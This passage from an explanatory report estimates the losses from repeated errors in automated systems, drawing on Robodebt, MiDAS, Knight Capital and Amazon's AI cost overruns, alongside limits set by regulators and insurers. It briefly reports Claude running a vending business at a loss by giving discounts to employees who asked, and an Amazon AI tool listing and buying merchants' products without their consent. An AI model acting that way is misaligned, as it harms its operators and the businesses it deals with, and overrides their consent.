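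Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency completed its review two years after the automatic findings ended and refunded about $21 million. By then, it had seized people's tax refunds and taken money from their wages, and some people had gone bankrupt, which repayment could not undo. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. Later that year, the state agreed to settle the case for $20 million.

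### Australia's Robodebt scheme, 2015–19

Australia's Robodebt scheme used tax records to look for welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only a total for a longer period, usually a year. The scheme divided that total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 13. Averaging would show A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the person would appear to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits. The government then asked the person to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before.

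In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement between the government and the people it had pursued. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, established who had known what and when:

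| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging does not fit the law on benefits |
| July 2015 | The scheme begins with a pilot |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member rules that averaging alone cannot prove a debt |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice reaches the same conclusion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that debts based on averaging alone are unlawful |
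| November 2019 | The government stops raising such debts |
| May 2020 | The government announces refunds |

Officials therefore knew about the legal problem seven months before the scheme began. If that counts as detection, D was zero and the whole loss came from the 52 months it took to stop the scheme. If detection is dated from the tribunal's first ruling instead, R was still 32 months. Had the government claimed the money at a steady pace, it would have claimed about A$1.1 billion of the A$1.763 billion after that ruling. The pace was not steady, so this is only a rough figure.

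Several decisions kept the scheme running. The proposal to the cabinet did not mention the lawyers' objection. When the tribunal ruled against a debt, the department neither appealed nor stopped using averaging, and the ruling affected only the person who brought the case. In effect, the department treated a fault as a series of slips and corrected them one at a time. The law firm's advice remained a draft because the department never asked for the final version.

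The scheme also looked profitable. The government had expected it to save several billion dollars, and every wrong debt that someone paid counted as a success. Michigan's agency collected penalties on its false findings. In both cases, the cost per wrong step, c, was high for the person accused but at first negative for the organization that could have stopped the errors. Overpaid customers have the same reason to stay silent, but they do not control the refund agent. When an organization gains from its own errors, someone else should also judge whether they are errors.

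Savings on paper did not last either. The Royal Commission put the net cost of the scheme to the government at about A$565 million.

Refunds could not repair all the harm. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who took their own lives after receiving debt notices. Many others described years of fear and shame. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million to the refunds, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million after new evidence emerged about what officials had known. Some of the people the government had pursued were still waiting for compensation almost six years after the scheme stopped.

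### Amazon's spending on a failed AI job, 2026

On July 30, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon had spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project and had taken five months to notice the overspending. PYMNTS's *Amazon Contends With Unplanned Overspending on AI* relays the report, which was based on accounts from several people familiar with a staff meeting that week. The project, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to match author details with product listings, ran 860% over budget.

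TechRadar has called this a coding project and says in its web address that Amazon "admits" the spending. Udinmwen (2026), writing for the same outlet in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, attributes the spending to AI agents. The *Financial Times*'s sources described a matching job. Amazon's public statement neither confirms nor denies the figures. A spokesperson told PYMNTS that the newspaper had picked out "small, isolated examples" that did not reflect how teams across the company used AI. The case is therefore plausible, but it rests on unnamed sources, whereas the Knight and Robodebt cases are supported by official findings.

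The reported figures imply a budget of about $187,500 and an overrun of about $1.6 million. At a steady rate, the project would have spent about $12,000 a day and used up its budget in 16 days. A hard cap at twice the budget would have stopped it after about a month and saved more than $1.4 million. The overrun was mainly due to slow detection, since the project spent only about $8 a minute, less than a millionth of the rate at which Knight lost money.

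The sources did not say what caused the overrun at Amazon. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* suggests that a program might have sent the same request repeatedly, or processed the whole catalog instead of a sample, but these are the outlet's own guesses. It also points out that buggy code often crashes, while a misconfigured AI job can keep running and adding to the bill. If the bill arrives monthly, a fault that starts just after one bill can run for a month before the finance department sees any evidence of it.

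Jacobs, in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*, describes another overrun at the company. A project to speed up deliveries cost an unplanned $134,000, and staff took more than two weeks to notice. That is at most about $9,600 a day, compared with about $10,700 a day on the author-matching job. The author-matching overrun was 12 times as large in total, mostly because it lasted much longer. A third project, a financial auditing tool, cost an unplanned $541,000, but neither account gives the time it took to detect.

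Amazon's size may have contributed to the delay. The company takes in more than $180 billion a quarter, so $12,000 a day is too small to notice in its total spending, though it would show in the project's own budget if someone was watching. Amazon had also ranked staff by their AI use, according to The Next Web, and some had deliberately inflated it. In a company that rewards high usage, a rising bill may not look like an error. Amazon has since dropped the ranking, and Jacobs reports that its engineers are building automatic limits and better tracking of spending.

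Amazon was already examining other problems with its use of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in one week in March, and that an internal document at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents. Among other steps, Amazon responded with a rule on who must sign off on such changes.

### Wrong product listings, 2025–26

Another Amazon system made errors that reached customers directly. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants' Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes an experimental tool that listed products from other companies' websites on Amazon, sometimes incorrectly, and bought them on behalf of Amazon's customers.

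Sarah Burzio, who owns a stationery business and does not sell on Amazon, noticed a flurry of orders from strange e-mail addresses around Christmas 2025. She was getting customers, so at first she did not worry, but then people began to complain. Her experience fits the earlier pattern in which people seldom report an error that benefits them.

This case cannot support a calculation. The report does not establish how many listings were wrong, how long the errors lasted, what they cost or when Amazon first knew. Customers may also have been complaining about many different mistakes that had no common cause.

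### The cases compared

| Case | Repeated error | Number | Time until someone knew | Time from then until it stopped | Cost | Main factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Unwanted trade | Over 4 million | Unknown, probably minutes | Unknown, probably most of 45 minutes | Over $460 million | Volume and stopping time |
| CrowdStrike | Crashed computer | About 8.5 million | Unknown, under 78 minutes | Unknown, under 78 minutes; repairs took about 11 days | Unknown | Volume and repair time |
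| MiDAS | False fraud finding | About 34,000 by the program alone | Unknown, at most 18 months | Unknown, at least 4 months | $41 million in refunds and settlement; other harm unknown | Error rate and duration |
| Robodebt | Unlawful debt claim | About 433,000 people | Known before the start | 52 months | A$1.763 billion claimed; other harm unknown | Stopping time |
| Amazon, author matching | Paid request to a model | Unknown | 5 months | Unknown | $1.8 million | Detection delay |
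| Amazon, listings | Wrong product listing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The costs are not directly comparable because Knight's is a trading loss, while Robodebt's is the amount the government claimed from people. It collected less than half of that.

### How well the basic formula fits

The basic formula fits Amazon's two overruns reasonably well, where the loss grew roughly in proportion to time. The other cases depart from it in ways a company can allow for.

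The fault at Knight turned 212 customer orders into millions of trades, so an estimate based on the number of customer orders would have been far too low. The refund agent could have a similar fault. If a program stopped recording that it had paid a refund, it might pay the same one again every second. At $60 each, that would cost $162,000 in 45 minutes, more than the misread return window costs in 22 days. The company should therefore base its worst-case estimate on the fastest rate at which the agent can pay, not the rate at which customers make requests.

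Knight's cost per trade also probably rose as the trades accumulated, because its buying pushed prices up and its selling pushed them down. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades during those 45 minutes, and prices moved by more than 10%. The attempted repair also increased the number of bad trades, so stopping in half the time would probably have saved more than half the loss.

If CrowdStrike had stopped its faulty update in half the time, it might have prevented fewer than half of the crashes. Only computers that were online could receive the update, and once most of them had it, few more crashed. The company has not published how many computers crashed in each minute, so the size of this effect is unknown.

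CrowdStrike, MiDAS and Robodebt all show that an error can go on costing money after the system has stopped making new ones. A fuller estimate adds the time to repair:

loss = N × (c + u × W)

N is the number of wrong steps, c the immediate cost of each one, u the cost per day of leaving it uncorrected, and W the average number of days until someone corrects it. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 1,760 valid claims, and each refusal costs the company $2 a day in complaints and lost business. If the company takes 30 days on average to find and pay these customers, the delay costs $105,600, the same as it loses from 1,760 wrong refunds of $60 in the running example. Good records of who was affected reduce W, but even the fastest repair can't make up for irreversible harm.

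D is also harder to define for an organization than for one person. At Knight, staff received warnings they did not read. In Robodebt, lawyers understood the problem, but the cabinet did not hear of their advice. The running example assumes that the company takes a day to stop the agent once someone responsible knows. That is realistic only if this person has the authority to stop it and doesn't have to persuade someone who benefits from keeping it running. If a customer-service clerk spots the misread return window on day 3 but a manager halts the agent only on day 22, a faster monitor would save at most the first three days' losses, or $14,400 of the $105,600.

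### Why these cases cannot give frequencies

All these failures became public because they were large, strange or unlawful. No matching record exists of the times a trading firm missed a server and nothing happened, or an agency found a bad rule in its first week. The refund company therefore cannot base its estimate of four faults a year on this list, or assume that its own faults will be as expensive.

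Hindsight also makes warnings look more useful than they were. The SEC says that staff at Knight generally did not review messages like the 97 e-mails, which suggests that such messages also arrived on ordinary days. If dozens of harmless ones arrived each week, an engineer who investigated them all would have faced many false alarms before August 1. Judging the e-mails as an alarm requires knowing how many arrived on days when nothing went wrong, and the SEC's order does not include that number.

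A company can still use these cases as scenarios for estimating a stressed loss. The refund company could suppose that its agent paid refunds in a loop, as Knight's program in effect did, and calculate that a $150,000 cap would halt it after about 42 minutes. It could also ask who has the authority to stop the agent if a complaint arrives at 9:30 on a Saturday morning, and run a timed drill to see how long that person takes.

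## Limits set by regulators, insurers and companies

When Knight Capital lost $460 million in 2012, US regulators already required brokers to have automatic limits that could have prevented most of the loss. Insurers limit what they will pay for AI failures, and companies limit what their own staff and programs may do. Each limit acts on a different term of the exposure formula, and the choice of term suggests which losses the people who set the limit fear most.

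### The US market access rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule covers firms that can send orders directly to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010).

The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires a firm's systems to reject any order that would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject apparent duplicates and orders that exceed limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period. The rule contains no figures, so each firm chooses its own "appropriate" limits. The firm reviews its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive certifies every year that they comply. The firm must keep direct and exclusive control of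 the financial limits, even when the orders come from a customer's program.

These limits restrict how much money a fault can put at risk, however long people take to notice it. A refund company could set similar limits. If the agent paid the same $60 refund every second, a $150,000 cap would halt it after about 42 minutes. A limit of 20 payments a minute, far above the normal average of 1.4, would halt it after 20 seconds and $1,200. A check that blocks duplicate refunds would stop the loop at the second payment. None of these would catch the misread return window, because each wrong refund is a separate payment of ordinary size.

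### What the SEC faulted at Knight

The case against Knight was the first under the rule, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. The SEC found that Knight had been breaking the rule since July 14, 2011, more than a year before the loss. Knight's offense was lacking adequate controls, so it would have broken the rule even if its trading program had never failed.

Most of Knight's controls against mistaken orders applied before orders reached the program that failed. Nothing compared the orders leaving that program with the orders entering it. One control kept an order's price within 9.5% of the market price, but it did not apply to the 212 orders that set off the fault, because customers had sent them before the market opened. Some trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders that were still outstanding. One group elsewhere in the firm already had a control that automatically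 shut down some of its strategies when losses passed a limit.

This gives the refund company a reason to put the cap in the payment system, the last program to act before money leaves. A cap in the agent's instructions is much weaker, because an agent that misreads one of its instructions can also misread the cap.

The $12 million penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had lost, so it can't have added much to the firm's own reasons for caution. A better justification for the rule is that a firm's errors also lose other people money. Knight's trades moved the market, which gave some investors worse prices. A firm that considers only its own losses will tend to set its limits too high to protect other people.

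### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, relies more on people. Most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are certain regulated products, their safety components, and systems for any of eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. These duties probably would not apply to an online shop's refund agent.

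Under the EU AI Act, a system that decides who must repay public benefits would be high-risk. But the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce its output, so Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used fixed arithmetic, would probably not be covered.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, maximum detection delay or maximum stopping time, so an office whose reviewers catch 30% of errors cannot tell from it whether that is enough. It specifies a number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where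 two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 applies to deployers, the organizations that use a system. They must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Monitoring can shorten D, and clear authority to suspend can shorten R.

Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months. Logs help an organization find and repay the people affected, but six months may be too short. Michigan's program issued false fraud findings for 22 months. If an agency kept only six months of logs and discovered such a fault at the end, it would have no logs for most of the people it had accused.

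Article 73 requires suppliers to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The supplier normally has at most 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for a widespread infringement or for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Because these periods start when the supplier learns of the incident, they do not shorten D for the organization where it happened, but they could shorten it for others. If 50 offices use the same system and one discovers a fault, a prompt report lets the authorities warn the other 49.

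Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act suits agents poorly because it assumes a system with clear boundaries and stable risks. They describe a trial in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked, and the business lost money. A later version tried by the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000. No single sale would have counted as a serious incident, and the problem was visible only across many sales.

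Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people. This is a strong objection to having someone follow every step, a practice that the experiments on reviewers also give reason to doubt. It is a weaker objection to monitoring totals and keeping a way to stop the system, because both work with an agent that acts alone.

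The EU has not yet tested these duties in practice. Amendments in 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type.

### Why insurers fear shared failures

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each customer has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of an AI fault. The insurer should expect to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of yearly claims is about $10 million, and claims would very rarely exceed $130 million in a year.

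Now suppose all the customers use the same model, which fails for all of them in one year out of 100. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer needs $10 billion to pay the claims when the model fails. If investors want an 8% return on that capital, the insurer must pay them $800 million a year. It would have to charge each customer about $90,000 to cover an expected loss of $10,000. If the faults were independent, a reserve of $50 million would be ample and would add only $400 to each premium.

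Real customers fall between these extremes, but by the variance formula, a correlation of only 0.1 would raise the standard deviation from $10 million to about $315 million. Selling more policies would not help much if the new customers used the same model. The insurer could limit how many of its customers depend on each model, but different companies' models also tend to make the same mistakes.

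In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusion. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

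An exclusion is poor evidence that a particular agent is unreliable. In the example, each customer has only a 1% chance of a loss, whether or not the losses happen at the same time. An exclusion also doesn't reduce the potential loss, which the company running the agent must then pay in full.

Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025, the Canadian firm Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses that occur when an AI system performs worse than expected. Such a policy suits faults better than slips. If the insurer had assessed the refund agent at an error rate of 1%, the company would bear the cost of the 20 ordinary wrong refunds a day, and only the 80 extra ones might be grounds for a claim. The company would need reliable audits to prove that the error rate had risen.

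Insurance can also weaken a company's incentive to detect faults early. Suppose the company pays the first $50,000 of a loss and its policy covers the next $100,000. The refund agent's fault costs $4,800 a day, so the company bears the full cost for about ten days. From then until about day 31, the insurer pays the full $4,800 a day. An insurer therefore has good reason to require regular audits or a hard cap in the policy.

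### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents within a week. During the longest, on March 5, shoppers could not check out or see prices for nearly six hours. NDTV, citing a *Business Insider* report on internal documents, puts the loss that day at 6.3 million orders, compared with 120,000 in an incident on March 2.

Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval before making AI-assisted changes. A briefing note for staff described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the causes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times* saw two versions of the note, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the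 meeting.

*'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes Amazon's denial that junior and mid-level engineers need senior approval for such changes. In its own statement, Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false. It also says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

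The two accounts directly contradict each other only on the sign-off rule, and neither side has published a document that would settle it. Their other claims could all be true. An engineer can make a change with an AI tool's advice and still write all the code, and the briefing described a trend since the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's statement covers incidents from about one week.

Amazon did tighten approvals more generally, according to NDTV. For 90 days, engineers working on about 335 critical systems would have to document each change, get two people to review it, and use a program that enforces the company's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction". These requirements would be consistent with Amazon's claim that it had none specifically for AI.

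### Error rate, delay or reach

Sign-off is a form of prior approval, so it mainly lowers the error rate. It doesn't shorten an outage once a bad change gets through, or limit how many shoppers the change affects. By Amazon's own account, reach was a problem in the AI-related incident, because its systems let one team's error have a broader impact than it should have.

Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in the six-hour outage on March 5, according to second-hand figures. If we assume reviewers would catch 70% of such changes, the average loss per bad change would fall to 1.9 million orders, though each one they missed would still lose Amazon 6.3 million. If Amazon had ended the outage after one hour, it would have lost about 1.05 million orders. If it had first released the change to 5% of shoppers, it would have lost about 315,000, even over six hours. Review would reduce the average loss more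 than the shorter outage only if reviewers caught more than about 83% of bad changes, and more than the 5% release only if they caught more than 95%.

A rule for AI-assisted changes alone might also have missed the worst outage. NDTV reports that Amazon's AI tool contributed to the March 2 incident, while the March 5 outage followed a change released without the formal approval process. If that is right and, as Amazon says, AI played a part in only one incident, about 98% of the orders lost on those two days had nothing to do with AI. Requiring another approval would not have helped on March 5 unless the release system blocked changes that lacked it. Knight's $2 million limit had the same weakness, because nothing enforced it.

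Senior engineers' time is limited too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each developer submitted about 44 changes a month. A senior engineer at Amazon who had to approve that many from each of five colleagues would do about ten reviews per working day, which would take two and a half hours at 15 minutes each. Amazon had cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January. According to Techzine, several engineers had told the *Financial Times* that they were dealing with more urgent incidents because of layoffs, but Amazon denies that the cuts caused more disruptions.

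An earlier case at Amazon's cloud division raised the same choice between requiring review and narrowing permissions. After an AI agent was involved in a disruption in December 2025, the company blamed misconfigured access permissions, GeekWire reported. It then required a colleague's review before anyone received access to live systems, according to The Stack. Narrower permissions limit the damage whatever the agent does, but a review limits it only if the reviewer notices that the permissions are too broad. Amazon also said that no customers had contacted it about the disruption, so waiting for complaints would have been a poor way to detect it.

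On October 27, 2026, Amazon published a revised guideline on the role of its software engineers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) introduces a memo that tells staff to judge work by long-term outcomes. The memo calls measures such as AI use and the number of code changes deeply flawed. Engineers could make fewer unnecessary changes if they no longer feel pressure to produce them. But the memo acknowledges that outcomes can arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends, so relying on them is a slow way to discover a fault.

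A guideline on how to judge engineers' work is weak evidence about who approves their changes. The 90-day measures would have ended in June unless Amazon extended them. It is therefore unclear whether any form of the sign-off rule is still in force, and Amazon says it never had such a rule.

### Where the limits agree and differ

| Limit | What it mainly restricts | Does it depend on someone noticing an error? |
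|---|---|---|
| Market access rule | Total value at stake | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Detection delay and stopping time | Yes |
| Insurance limit or exclusion | The insurer's share of the loss | No |
| Amazon's sign-off rule, as reported | Error rate | Yes |
| Amazon's 90-day measures, as reported | Error rate | Partly |

The market access rule, insurance limits and Amazon's automated checks all work without relying on a reviewer's attention. The market access rule caps a loss by stopping the wrong steps, while an insurance limit caps only the insurer's payments. The AI Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system, but in most cases someone still has to decide to stop it.

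The limits also protect different interests. Insurers' limits protect their own capital, and Amazon's protect its sales. The SEC's protect other investors as well as the firm, and the AI Act's protect people whose losses may never appear in the accounts of the organization that harmed them. This partly explains why the Act relies on human judgment, since a dollar cap does not limit how many people a system falsely accuses. A cap on the number of accusations would not have halted Michigan's program either, because its normal volume was about 60 fraud findings a day, most of them wrong.
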